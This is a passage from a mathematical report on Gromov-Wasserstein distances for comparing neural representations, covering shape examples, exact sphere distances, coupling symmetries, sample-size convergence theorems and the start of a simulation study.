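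### Five shapes and a topological explanation

Bertram and colleagues computed GW distances between five synthetic point clouds to give readers an intuition for the measure. They found that the ring and the torus were close, which they attribute to the two being "topologically equivalent". The sphere (a hollow surface) and the ball (a solid) were also close. The line was furthest from the other shapes, which they attribute to it "not allowing for circular matching of points".

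Two shapes are topologically equivalent if bending and stretching can turn one into the other without cutting or gluing. Equivalent shapes have the same numbers of separate pieces, loops that cannot shrink to a point, and enclosed cavities. These counts are called Betti numbers.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
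| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ring and the torus are not topologically equivalent, and neither are the sphere and the ball. (A filled-in torus can be shrunk to a ring, so those two would be equivalent in a looser sense.) The line and the ball are the only two shapes with the same hole counts, but they are far apart in GW distance, so topology can't be the reason for the grouping. The distances and weights that GW depends on explain the result.

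### Thin and fat tori

If a torus is the surface of a tube of radius $r$ around a ring of radius 1, each point on the torus is a distance $r$ from the nearest point on the ring. Matching each point to its nearest point on the ring changes the straight-line distance between any two points by at most $2r$, so the GW distance between the torus and the ring is at most $2r$.

The average is smaller than this worst case. The offsets of two randomly chosen points from the core have unrelated directions, and their difference has mean squared length $2r^2$. The GW distance is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$. For a tube of radius 0.1, this bound is 0.14, a tenth of the ring's distance from a single point ($\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$). As the tube gets thinner, the GW distance goes to zero, although the torus keeps its two loops and its cavity at every nonzero radius.

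The same argument gives no useful bound for a fat torus. One example is a square with opposite edges joined, which is simpler than the grid-cell rhombus but also has two equally long ways round. Suppose we measure distances along the surface and scale the torus and the ring so that the largest distance in each is 1. The lower bound described earlier, which sorts the two lists of distances and matches them in order, shows that the GW distance is at least 0.10, so no coupling can bring it near zero. Matching each point of the square to the ring by ignoring one of its two coordinates gives an upper bound of 0.21.

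### A line and a ring

The lower bound for the line and the ring takes only a short calculation. We again measure distances along the curve and scale both shapes so that the largest distance is 1. The line then has length 1 and the ring has circumference 2.

From any point on the ring, all distances between 0 and 1 are equally common, so the distance below which a fraction $t$ of the list lies is simply $t$. On the line, short distances are more common than long ones, because only points near opposite ends are far apart. There the corresponding distance is $1 - \sqrt{1-t}$. The lower bound on the squared GW distance is

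$$\int_0^1 \left(t - 1 + \sqrt{1-t}\right)^2 dt = \frac12 - \frac45 + \frac13 = \frac1{30},$$

so the GW distance is at least 0.18. The stronger bound, which compares each point's own profile of distances, raises this to $\sqrt{1/24} \approx 0.20$. It is stronger because the points on a ring all have the same profile, whereas a point at the end of a line has a very different profile from one in the middle.

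Two natural couplings give upper bounds on the distance. The first wraps the line round the ring until its ends meet. Most neighbours stay neighbours, but the two ends, which are the most distant points on the line, become neighbours too. The second squashes the ring onto the line, so that two points on the ring map to each point on the line. This preserves distances along each side of the ring, but it merges points that face each other across the ring, which can be as much as 1 apart. Both couplings give an average squared mismatch of exactly 1/12, so the upper bound is about 0.29.

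The GW distance between the line and the ring is therefore between 0.20 and 0.29. Bertram and colleagues are right that a line allows no circular matching, and these numbers show how much forcing one distorts the distances. The distance between the ring and the square torus, scaled in the same way, is between 0.10 and 0.21, so even a fat torus is probably closer to a ring than a line is.

Exact values are hard to calculate even for simple shapes. Ji and Tuzhilin (2021), in *Gromov-Hausdorff Distance Between Segment and Circle*, had to introduce new concepts to calculate the older, worst-case Gromov-Hausdorff distance between a line segment and a circle.

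### The exact distance between a circle and a sphere

Spheres are an exception, because Arya and colleagues found the exact distance between unit spheres of any two dimensions, with points spread evenly and straight-line distances. They call a pair of opposite points a 0-sphere, a circle a 1-sphere and an ordinary sphere a 2-sphere. They use the variant of the distance with $p=4$ and $q=2$, which compares squared distances, takes a fourth root and halves the result.

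The best coupling is what they call the equatorial coupling. For a circle and a sphere, it slides each point of the sphere along its line of longitude to the equator and matches it to the point of the circle there. The two poles could go anywhere, but they carry no weight. In higher dimensions the coupling keeps the first $m+1$ coordinates of each point on the $n$-sphere and rescales them to length 1. If $L$ is the average length of those coordinates before rescaling, the distance is

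$$d_{4,2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left[\frac{1}{m+1} + \frac{1}{n+1} - \frac{2L^2}{m+1}\right]^{1/4}, \qquad L = \frac{g(m+1)}{g(n+1)}, \qquad g(k) = \frac{\Gamma(k/2 + 1/2)}{\Gamma(k/2)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The proof is easiest to follow for the circle and the sphere.

1. Two points $x$ and $x'$ on a unit sphere have squared distance $2 - 2\,x\cdot x'$, so comparing squared distances amounts to comparing dot products. Expanding the square gives two terms that don't depend on the coupling, $4/2$ for the circle and $4/3$ for the sphere, minus $8J$. The quantity $J$ is the average of $(x \cdot x')(y \cdot y')$ over random pairs of matches, and the best coupling makes it as large as possible.
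2. $J$ is also the sum of the squared entries of a small table. The table has a row for each of the circle's two coordinates and a column for each of the sphere's three, and each entry is the average product of the two coordinates over all matched points. Because the circle and the sphere look the same from every direction, one can rotate both until only two entries are non-zero, the one pairing the first coordinates and the one pairing the second.
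3. Those two entries compete. A point on the circle has $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, so making $x_1$ large to follow $y_1$ leaves less for $x_2$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice turns this into a limit, $J \leq L^2/2$.
4. The equatorial coupling reaches the limit. The average distance of a point on the sphere from its axis is $L = \pi/4$, and each of the two entries is $\pi/8$, so $J = \pi^2/32$.

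The average squared mismatch between squared distances is therefore $10/3 - \pi^2/4 \approx 0.866$. Its fourth root is 0.965, and half of that is 0.482, the value Arya and colleagues report. The same two shapes are 0.93 apart in the convention that compares squared distances and takes a square root without halving.

Neither number can be converted into the distance of order 2 with unsquared distances. In that convention, the equatorial coupling gives an upper limit of 0.41, and the sorted lists of distances give a lower limit of 0.17. Arya and colleagues leave open whether the equatorial coupling is still the best one there. The gap may arise mostly because the lower limit is too low, since the sorted lists give only 0.276 in the squared case, where the exact value is 0.482.

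The formula also shows how quickly GW becomes less sensitive to dimension as the dimension grows. The distance between the 2-sphere and the 3-sphere is 0.400, but between the 100-sphere and the 101-sphere it is only about 0.07. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere are almost always nearly at right angles, so almost every distance is close to $\sqrt2$ whatever the exact dimension. Sansford and colleagues prove that clouds of independent random vectors behave this way even at moderate dimensions, provided the dimension is well above the logarithm of the number of points. Two recordings made up mostly of such noise could therefore have a small GW distance after rescaling, although they share no structure.

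### The five shapes at one size

These results make it possible to check the grouping in the synthetic comparison without the original clouds. The check uses a ring, a sphere and a ball of radius 1, a line of length 2, and a torus with a core of radius 1 and a tube of radius 0.1. Distances are straight-line, and the weight is spread evenly over each shape. The bounds below come from the couplings described above, the sorted distances and, for the line against the ring and the sphere, the profiles.

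| Pair | GW distance |
|---|---|
| Ring and thin torus | At most 0.14 |
| Ring and sphere | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Sphere and ball | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| Line and ball | At least 0.38 |
| Line and thin torus | At least 0.53 |
| Line and ring | At least 0.68 |
| Line and sphere | At least 0.70 |

The pattern in Bertram and colleagues' figure is largely what we should expect from the distances. Pushing each point of the ball straight outwards to the surface gives the upper limit on the distance between the sphere and the ball. *On a linear Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2021) cites Sturm's related theorem that optimal couplings between rotationally symmetric clouds send each point to a single destination. However, Arya and colleagues point out that the theorem requires clouds that fill a volume, which a hollow sphere doesn't.

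Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so pushing the points out to the surface moves them less on average as the dimension $d$ rises. The GW distance between the ball and the sphere is at most $2/\sqrt{(d+1)(d+2)}$, or about 0.02 for $d = 100$, even though the sphere has a cavity and the ball does not.

Size is another reason the line is far from the other shapes in the table. A line of length 2 is as wide as the ring, but its points are closer together on average, with a root-mean-square distance of 0.82 compared with 1.41 on the ring. This difference alone means the GW distance must be at least 0.60. Stretching the line until its root-mean-square distance matches the ring's lowers the overall bound from 0.68 to 0.41, so a good part of the original bound was due to size. Bertram and colleagues do not state in the text how they scaled the five clouds, so readers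 can't tell how much of the line's distance in the figure is due to its shape.

### Straight lines or paths along the surface

The examples so far have used both straight-line distance, which cuts through the empty middle of a ring, and path distance, which follows the curve. The choice between them changes the GW distance and determines whether it is sensitive to holes at all.

Cutting a gap in a ring of circumference 2 by removing 1% of it turns the ring topologically into a line. With straight-line distances, the GW distance between the cut ring and the intact one is at most 0.02, because stretching the remaining curve to close the gap moves no point by more than 0.01. With path distances, points on either side of the gap that were neighbours are now nearly 2 apart. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the profile bound on the GW distance approaches $\sqrt{1/12} \approx 0.29$, half of the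 intact ring's distance from a single point.

Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, found the same contrast with a figure of eight. Lin sampled 40 hypothetical stimuli along the curve and compared it with a version in which the two strands pass close to each other without touching. The straight-line distances were nearly the same for both versions, but the shortest-path distances differed clearly because a crossing creates shortcuts between many pairs of stimuli. Lin compared the distance tables stimulus by stimulus, though a GW solver can also take either kind of table as input.

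The sensitivity of path distances also means that noise in a few points can look like a change in topology. Researchers usually estimate paths from a network that joins each point to its nearest neighbours, as Sansford and colleagues did for the grid cells. One false link across a ring shortens a large share of all paths, and one missing link can lengthen them.

Path distances also affect the comparison of the circle with the sphere, putting the two closer together than straight-line distances do once the largest distance is scaled to 1 in both cases. Arya and colleagues show that the (4,2) distance between the unit circle and the unit sphere is exactly 0.482 with straight lines and between 0.461 and 0.734 with distances along the surface. These values are on different scales, because opposite points on a unit sphere are 2 apart in a straight line and $\pi$ apart along the surface. After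 scaling, the distance is 0.241 for straight lines and between 0.147 and 0.234 for paths.

Even with path distances, the GW distance between a space with a hole and one without can be arbitrarily small. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures the worst-case mismatch, has a lower bound for the circle. In *Gromov-Hausdorff distances from simply connected geodesic spaces to the circle*, Rodríguez Martín (2024) shows that any space with path distances in which every loop can shrink to a point is at least $\pi/4$ from a circle of circumference $2\pi$. A hemisphere is such a space, and its rim is a circle of that length. If 99.9% of the weight is on the rim and the rest is spread over the dome, the GW distance between the hemisphere and the circle is at most 0.14, and it goes to zero as the weight on the dome does. This is because no path over the dome between two rim points is shorter than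 the path along the rim, so the rim matches the circle perfectly and only pairs that include a point on the dome can contribute a mismatch. Similarly, a handful of neurons in the middle of a ring of a thousand can fill the hole and hardly change the GW distance.

This is often an advantage for a noisy recording, since a few stray neurons should not determine the result. But it also means that the GW distance to a ring, whether small or large, doesn't show whether a cloud has a hole. A researcher who wants to know that should count the holes, as Gardner and colleagues did with persistent homology, which estimates Betti numbers from a cloud of points.

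### The same ring with uneven density

A ring can also be far from another ring. *Joint Metric Space Embedding by Unbalanced OT with Gromov-Wasserstein Marginal Penalization* (2025) tests a related transport distance on such a pair, one circle with its weight spread evenly and one with a von Mises density, which resembles a bell curve wrapped around the circle. A parameter $\kappa$ controls how strongly the weight gathers on one side.

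Comparing each ring with a single point gives a lower bound on the GW distance between the two rings. At $\kappa = 1$, the density at the peak is about seven times the density on the opposite side, and the root-mean-square distance between points on the unit circle falls from 1.414 for the even ring to 1.265. The two rings are therefore at least 0.148 apart. Thickening the even ring into a torus with tube radius 0.1 moves it by at most 0.141. In this case, changing the density on an unchanged shape produces a larger GW distance than adding two topological features, a loop and a cavity.

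In the extreme case where nearly all the weight lies evenly on one half of a ring, path distances within that half are the same as on a line of the same length. The lopsided ring is then practically a line, so its Gromov-Wasserstein distance from the even ring is between about 0.20 and 0.29, the range calculated above.

### Many equally good matchings

The coupling behind a GW distance is often of interest in itself, because it gives a possible correspondence between the points in the two clouds. For symmetric shapes, the coupling can be arbitrary even when the distance is unambiguous.

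According to *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* (2026), two clouds with the same geometry and weights have only one optimal coupling if and only if the clouds have no symmetry. A cloud has no symmetry when every rearrangement that moves any of its points changes the distances or weights.

Suppose two animals watch a pattern moving in eight directions, and in each animal the eight responses form a regular octagon. The GW distance between the two decoding manifolds is zero. An octagon has 16 symmetries, eight rotations (including the identity) and eight reflections, so 16 couplings achieve zero mismatch. Only the identity matches every direction to itself. The other seven rotations match none correctly, four of the reflections match two, and the remaining four match none. A solver that picks one of the 16 at random therefore gets one of the eight directions right on average, the same as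 random guessing.

Labels can settle which of the 16 couplings is correct. One known pair of directions reduces them to two, and a second pair leaves only the correct one, unless its direction is the same as or opposite to the first. Without labels, the cloud has to be irregular enough to distinguish one coupling from the rest. Real clouds are never perfectly symmetric, so one coupling usually has the lowest mismatch, but if the irregularities are no larger than the noise, the noise determines which one. The other near-symmetries can remain as local minima. Houry and colleagues note that these minima encode the symmetries of the problem.

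A symmetric shape also has many best couplings with a shape unlike itself. Turning the circle before applying the equatorial coupling, or tilting the sphere, leaves the (4,2) distance at 0.482. The geometry therefore doesn't determine which great circle on the sphere corresponds to the circle.

Entropic regularisation can hide the problem, because it may replace the many solutions with a single one. *Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (Rioux, Goldfeld and Kato, 2023) shows that if the regularised problem has only one optimal coupling, rotating either cloud by one of its own symmetries must leave that coupling unchanged, because the rotated coupling is also optimal. For the two octagons, the coupling must therefore stay the same when one animal's octagon turns by 45 degrees and the other stays still, so each direction in one animal is matched equally to all eight directions in the other.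 A researcher who sees such an even coupling might conclude that the two representations have nothing in common, even though their geometry is identical.

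## What theorems say about sample size

Researchers usually record only some of the neurons in a region and use only some of the possible images. The GW distance between two such samples is a plug-in estimate of the distance between the populations they came from. Mémoli proved in 2011 that this estimate approaches the true distance as the samples grow. *Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (Zhang, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2022) gave the first results on how quickly it does so.

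### Two recordings of the same population

Suppose a brain region contains equal numbers of two types of neuron, A and B, and neurons of the same type respond identically. The population is then two points with weight 1/2 each, and we can set the distance between them to 1. Two laboratories each record $n$ neurons at random. A fraction $p$ of the first sample and a fraction $q$ of the second are type A.

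A coupling can match a neuron to one of the same type or to one of the other type. Now draw two matches at random. If both are same-type matches, or both are cross-type matches, the paired distances agree. If only one is a cross-type match, a distance of 0 is paired with a distance of 1. A coupling that puts a total weight $s$ on cross-type matches therefore has an average squared mismatch of $2s(1-s)$, which is smallest when $s$ is as close as possible to 0 or to 1. The proportions of the two types force $s$ to be at least $|p-q|$ and $1-s$ to be at least $|p+q-1|$, so

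$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = 2\delta(1-\delta), \qquad \delta = \min\left(|p-q|,\ |p+q-1|\right).$$

The minimum has a second term because the GW distance ignores labels. If $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.4$, swapping the two types makes the samples identical.

The true distance is zero because both samples come from the same population. With $n = 2$, half the time one sample contains both types and the other only one. The distance is 0.71 in that case and zero otherwise, so the average squared distance is 1/4. For large $n$, the average squared distance is about $0.66/\sqrt{n}$.

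| Neurons in each sample | Average squared distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.0066 | 0.074 |

These non-zero values are the sampling floor, the typical GW distance between two independent samples of the same population. The floor can be large. This population is 0.71 away from a single point, which has no structure, and two recordings of 100 neurons each typically differ by nearly a third of that distance.

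The floor depends on the population as well as on $n$. If 60% of the neurons belong to one type and 40% to the other, swapping the types seldom helps, and the average squared distance rises from about $0.66/\sqrt n$ to about $1.11/\sqrt n$. *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* derives this effect in general for populations with finitely many distinct points. When the true distance is zero, $\sqrt n$ times the squared distance converges to a fixed probability distribution as $n$ grows. The formula for that distribution takes a minimum over all the isometries between the two populations, because each symmetry of the population gives another way to match the samples.

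Populations without gaps have lower floors. If neurons are spread evenly along a line of length 1, sorting both samples and matching them in order gives an average squared distance of about $1/(3n)$, so the floor is at most that. For 100 neurons per sample this is 0.003, about a twentieth of the value for two equal types. On the line, a surplus of neurons at one end can be matched through many small shifts, but with two separate types each surplus neuron has to be matched across the whole gap.

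### A bound for every population

Exact formulas like these are rare, but one inequality holds for any pair of populations $X$ and $Y$ with samples $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$. Applying the triangle inequality twice gives

$$\left|\mathrm{GW}(\hat X, \hat Y) - \mathrm{GW}(X, Y)\right| \;\leq\; \mathrm{GW}(\hat X, X) + \mathrm{GW}(\hat Y, Y).$$

A sample and its population lie in the same space, so we can also compare them by ordinary optimal transport. Suppose a coupling moves $x$ to $y$ and $x'$ to $y'$. The distance between the two points then changes by at most $d(x,y) + d(x',y')$. Under the best transport coupling, each of these two terms has a root-mean-square value equal to the Wasserstein distance $W$, so the GW distance is at most $2W$. The error of the plug-in estimate is therefore at most

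$$2\,W(\hat X, X) + 2\,W(\hat Y, Y).$$

*Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov–Wasserstein Learning* (2026) describes the average of $W(\hat X, X)$ as a measure of how well $n$ random points approximate a population in its own metric. The bound holds for both straight-line and path distances, and it does not require searching for a coupling between $X$ and $Y$.

Dimension matters because $n$ random points in a $d$-dimensional cube leave gaps of roughly $n^{-1/d}$ times the side length, and transport has to spread the sample's weight across those gaps. With 1,000 points in 10 dimensions, the gaps are about half as wide as the cube, and even with a million points they are still about a quarter as wide.

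*Convergence of Empirical Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Kato and Wang, 2025) uses a known limit for ordinary transport to show that the average squared distance between two samples from the uniform distribution on a unit square shrinks at least as fast as $(\log n)/n$. With the factor of 2 above, the average is at most about $0.64\,(\log n)/n$ for large $n$, compared with $0.66/\sqrt n$ for the two types of neuron. A region whose neurons vary continuously along two features can therefore have a much lower floor than one whose neurons fall into discrete types.

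### Rates for bounded clouds

The stability bound is too pessimistic when the true distance is above zero, because it treats every displacement of a sample point as harmful. Sharper theorems bound the error in the squared distance. Suppose both populations are bounded sets in Euclidean spaces, each sample consists of $n$ independent points, and $d$ is the smaller of the two spaces' dimensions. Then

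$$\text{average of } \left|\mathrm{GW}(\hat X,\hat Y)^2 - \mathrm{GW}(X,Y)^2\right| \;\leq\; C\, n^{-2/\max(d,4)},$$

with an extra factor of $\log n$ when $d = 4$. The constant $C$ depends on the sizes and dimensions of the two spaces, but not on $n$ or on how the populations distribute their weight. If the samples differ in size, the smaller one sets the rate.

Zhang and colleagues proved this for the variant that compares squared distances. Their first version had the larger of the two dimensions in the exponent. Other researchers pointed out in a follow-up paper that the smaller one should suffice, and Zhang and colleagues then proved it in full. They also showed that for some populations the plug-in estimate does no better.

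Kato and Wang showed that no estimator can improve the worst-case rate for distributions in the unit ball by more than a logarithmic factor. They also extended the upper bound to unbounded populations, provided that extreme values are rare enough. For two 10-dimensional populations, their condition requires finite moments of order slightly above 105, which Gaussian distributions satisfy. They also constructed one-dimensional populations with very heavy tails for which the error shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/11}$, so halving it takes at least 2,048 times as many points. Squared distances make this problem worse, because the objective then contains fourth powers of the data. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so boundedness is a mild assumption for recordings.

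Paliy (2026), in *Empirical Convergence of Even-Order Gromov-Wasserstein Functionals*, extended the same upper rate to all variants with even exponents. This excluded the usual distance of order 2, which compares plain distances. Leung, Okada and Wong covered that case in July 2026, in *Sample Complexity for the 2-Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, so the formula above also applies to the GW distance used in this report's examples.

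In November the same three researchers published *The Rate of Convergence of Empirical (p, q)-Gromov–Wasserstein Distances*, which covers every order $p > 0$ and every power $q \geq 1$ of the distances. The rate is the same for orders of 2 and above. For order 1 it is $n^{-1/\max(d,2)}$, again with a logarithm at the critical dimension, $d = 2$. The paper also proves matching lower bounds on Euclidean balls, a question Paliy had left open for even exponents when $d$ is 4 or more.

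The general rate is no faster than $n^{-1/2}$, however low-dimensional the data. Leung and colleagues show this with a population of two points, one unit apart, in which one point has weight $\theta$. Its squared GW distance from a single point is $2\theta(1-\theta)$. With $\theta = 0.2$ the true value is 0.32, and an estimate from a sample of 100 is typically off by about 0.05 in either direction because the sampled proportion varies. The plug-in estimate can therefore be too low, except when the true distance is zero, where it can only be too high.

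All these theorems assume that the two samples are independent. This assumption is reasonable for neurons recorded in different animals, but not for stimuli that an experimenter shows to both. If two systems arrange the same stimuli identically, matching each stimulus to itself gives a distance of zero for any $n$. Sampling then adds nothing to the distance between the decoding manifolds, although measurement noise can still make it positive.

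### Why the smaller dimension sets the rate

Comparing a 10-dimensional cloud with a two-dimensional one takes fewer samples than comparing it with another 10-dimensional one. The simplest case is the distance from a cloud to a single point, which is the root-mean-square distance between pairs of points in the cloud. Estimating it means averaging over pairs of sampled points, and the error of such an average shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. Kato and Wang prove the same rate when one population consists of finitely many points and the other has a finite eighth moment.

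The general proof is easiest to follow for squared distances.

1. After centring both clouds, Zhang and colleagues expand the square, as in the triangle example earlier. Some terms depend only on one cloud or the other, and their errors shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. The remaining terms depend on the coupling, and one of them is quadratic in it.
2. They remove the quadratic term by introducing a matrix $A$, with a row for each axis of the first space and a column for each axis of the second. The coupling-dependent part becomes
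$$\min_A \left\{ 32\,\|A\|^2 + \mathrm{OT}_A \right\},$$
where $\|A\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\mathrm{OT}_A$ is the lowest cost of an ordinary transport problem. In that problem, matching $x$ to $y$ costs $-4\|x\|^2\|y\|^2 - 32\,x^{\top}\!Ay$.
3. Every ordinary transport problem has a dual problem, in which one assigns a price $f(x)$ to each point of the first cloud and $g(y)$ to each point of the second. The two prices for a pair may never add up to more than the cost of matching it. The highest achievable average of $f$ plus average of $g$ equals the lowest transport cost. The sampling error is therefore at most the largest gap, over all the prices that could be optimal, between a sample average and a population average.
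4. That gap depends on how many essentially different price functions there are. Here the optimal prices are concave functions with bounded slope. To approximate all such functions of $d$ variables within $\eta$, one needs a list whose length grows like the exponential of $\eta^{-d/2}$. Weighing this variety against $n$ random points gives an error of $n^{-2/d}$ when $d$ is above 4.
5. The prices on one side determine the prices on the other, because the best $g(y)$ is the minimum over $x$ of the cost minus $f(x)$. Changing $f$ by at most $\eta$ changes $g$ by at most $\eta$. So for a given cost, the second set of price functions is no more varied than the first, even if the second cloud has many more dimensions. The proof can therefore count the functions on whichever cloud has fewer.

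Expanding the square doesn't work directly for plain distances, so Leung and colleagues used a formula from integral geometry in their July paper. In this formula, the chance that a random flat cut through space separates two points is proportional to the distance between them. Recording which side of every cut a point lies on gives the point an infinite list of features, of the kind that the solver by Houry and colleagues uses, and the expansion then works. The resulting transport costs are not concave, so the proof adds a correction that depends on only one of the clouds.

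In their November paper, they move from the populations to the samples in many tiny steps instead of using such formulas. At each step they hold one copy of the coupling fixed, much as practical solvers do.

None of this helps with the sampling floor in high dimensions. Two samples of the same population have the same dimension, so the convergence rate can't benefit from one being lower-dimensional than the other.

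### From rates to numbers of points

A rate describes how the bound changes with $n$, but it doesn't give the size of the error at any particular $n$, because nobody has a useful value for $C$. The table shows how many times larger the sample must be for a given reduction in the bound, using the general rates. The last column is for the unsquared distance between two samples from the same population.

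| Dimension $d$ | To halve the error in the squared distance | To halve the sampling floor |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,024 | About 1 million |

For some populations, the floor can fall faster as the sample grows. Halving it takes 4 times as many points for the evenly filled line, but the full 16 times as many for the two types of neuron.

The last column is larger because of the square root. We can write the error in the distance as

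$$\left|\mathrm{GW}(\hat X,\hat Y) - \mathrm{GW}(X,Y)\right| = \frac{\left|\mathrm{GW}(\hat X,\hat Y)^2 - \mathrm{GW}(X,Y)^2\right|}{\mathrm{GW}(\hat X,\hat Y) + \mathrm{GW}(X,Y)}.$$

The error in the plug-in distance equals the error in the squared distance divided by the sum of the plug-in and true distances. If the true distance is positive, this sum stays away from zero, so both errors shrink at the same rate. If the true distance is zero, the plug-in distance is the square root of the error in the squared distance. For example, if the estimated squared distance is 0.01 too high, the plug-in distance is about 1.005 when the true distance is 1, but 0.1 when the true distance is 0.

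Small distances are therefore the least reliable, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to show that two animals, or two training runs of a network, have the same geometry. The estimated distance between two very different clouds may be accurate to a few per cent at a sample size where two samples from the same cloud still look clearly different.

Repeating the experiment with fresh samples does not reveal the problem, because the estimate would be wrong by nearly the same amount each time. Replacing one of the $n$ points affects matches that carry only $1/n$ of the weight, and so at most about $2/n$ of the pairs of matches. Kato and Wang use this kind of limit to bound how far the error in a single experiment can exceed its typical size. For bounded clouds, the random variation from one pair of samples to the next is of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, while the average error can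 be of order $n^{-2/d}$. Ignoring the constants, these are 0.03 and 0.25 for 1,000 points in 10 dimensions, so a small error bar would not show that the average error is small.

### What entropic regularisation buys

Zhang and colleagues proved that, with a fixed entropic penalty $\varepsilon$ and squared distances, the plug-in error of the regularised value shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* proves the same rate for any choice of distances on finite spaces, with or without the penalty.

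The finite-space result applies to brain regions, since each has a finite number of neurons, but its bound grows with the square root of the number of distinct points in the population. For a region of a million distinct neurons, the bound would become informative only with a sample in the millions.

The constant in the entropic bound also matters, because it grows very quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For two 10-dimensional clouds, the fastest-growing part of the bound by Zhang and colleagues is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-27}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by about 134 million. The true dependence is probably much milder, and Zhang and colleagues say their bound could possibly be improved. But some growth is unavoidable, because as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero the regularised value approaches the ordinary one, which converges more slowly as the sample grows.

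Keeping $\varepsilon$ large avoids this problem but introduces a bias. Zhang and colleagues show that the regularised minimum differs from the true squared distance by at most a constant times $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, and more data do not reduce this difference. A researcher who wants the unregularised distance has to shrink $\varepsilon$ as the sample grows, and the lower bound by Kato and Wang applies to that procedure as it does to any other. The penalty therefore gives researchers a different quantity that is easier to estimate, but it does not make the original distance easier to estimate in the worst case.

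That quantity may be good enough for ranking pairs of representations if every comparison uses the same $\varepsilon$ and the same scaling. Li and Chen (2026), in *Quantitative Stability and Sample Complexity for Regularized Gromov–Wasserstein Distance*, show that the fast rate does not require an entropic penalty. They prove an $n^{-1/2}$ rate for a broad family of penalties, including Tsallis penalties, which allow entries of the coupling to be exactly zero. Entropic couplings always match every point at least slightly to every other.

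Li and Chen also prove a version of the stability bound. If the two populations move slightly, the regularised value changes by at most a constant times the ordinary transport distance they move. The proof works by carrying the old coupling along with the moving points, which changes the mismatch only a little and never increases the penalty.

The coupling is less stable than the value. Li and Chen prove that it changes gradually when $\varepsilon$ is large enough to make the best coupling unique. For the entropic penalty and the usual order-2 distance, their sufficient condition requires $\varepsilon$ to exceed 2, even for small clouds. In the earlier example of two points one unit apart, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 already spread the coupling evenly over all matches, so for that cloud the guarantee applies only when the coupling no longer shows which point corresponds to which. Smaller values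 of $\varepsilon$ may work well in practice, but this theorem does not cover them.

### Low-dimensional shapes in high-dimensional spaces

The dimension in the Euclidean theorems is the number of axes of the space, not the dimension of the shape inside it. An encoding manifold built from 48 stimulus conditions has 48 axes. If the error in the squared distance between two such clouds shrank at exactly the theorems' rate, halving it would take 17 million times as many neurons. But neural clouds often lie near a shape of much lower dimension, like the ring of head-direction cells or the torus of grid cells.

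If the cloud lies in a flat subspace, one can apply the theorem with the dimension of that subspace. Rotating the axes doesn't change the GW distance, so one can align them with the subspace and drop the unused ones. This can fail for a curved shape, because even a closed curve, which is one-dimensional, can bend through all 48 axes.

The November paper by Leung and colleagues solves this problem for path distances. If one population lies on a smooth curved surface of dimension $d$ (a Riemannian manifold), and distances are measured along that surface, then $d$ determines the convergence rate, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. The other population can be almost any bounded space of finite dimension. A ring has $d = 1$ and a torus has $d = 2$, so for both the error in the squared distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The theorem assumes exact path distances, so it doesn't cover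 the error from estimating them with a graph of neighbouring points.

*Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* reports that earlier work showed the rates adapt to a form of intrinsic dimension for squared Euclidean distances. Neither result covers the usual GW distance with unsquared Euclidean distances on a curved shape, which is what a researcher computes by giving a standard solver the Euclidean distances between activity vectors.

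The stability bound fills part of this gap. Rates for ordinary transport depend on how many small balls it takes to cover the shape, which reflects the shape's own dimension. Let $k$ be the larger of the two shapes' own dimensions. The error in the unsquared distance is at most of order $n^{-1/\max(k,4)}$, apart from a possible logarithm at $k = 4$. For two samples of the same population, this is the general rate in the table above with $k$ in place of the number of axes. So having more neurons or stimuli does not worsen the sampling floor of a ring or a torus.

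The faster rate for clouds that really differ remains unproved in this setting. For a ring and a torus with straight-line distances, the stability bound guarantees only that the error halves with 16 times as many points, though 4 times as many would probably be enough. The proof for path distances may be easy to extend, because it relies on limits to how sharply the distance function bends, and straight-line distances on a smooth surface should satisfy similar limits.

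Noise is a more serious obstacle to applying these results. Independent noise in every neuron pushes points off the surface in all directions, so the noisy distribution has as many dimensions as there are neurons. Still, by the stability argument, noise that displaces the points of a cloud by a root-mean-square distance $s$ changes that cloud's GW distance to any other by at most $2s$. Only more trials reduce this contribution, as with the noise in a single distance.

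## What simulations show about sample size, and how to guard against it

The theorems do not give the size of the error at a particular number of points. Simulations can measure it if the exact distance between the two populations is known, as it is for spheres.

### Sampling points from spheres

Arya and colleagues tested the circle against the sphere, the circle against the 3-sphere, and the sphere against the 3-sphere. In their (4,2) convention, the exact distances are 0.482, 0.526 and 0.400. They took between 10 and 200 points from each shape, in steps of 10, and ran 20 trials of every combination of three choices:

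- **Points.** They either drew points at random or used farthest-point sampling, which starts with a million random points and repeatedly picks the one farthest from those already chosen.
- **Weights.** They gave every point the same weight, or weighted each point by the share of the sphere that is closer to it than to any other chosen point (its Voronoi cell).
- **Solver.** They used a conditional-gradient solver without regularisation from the package Python Optimal Transport, or an entropic solver with a regularisation parameter of 0.01 from Optimal Transport Tools.

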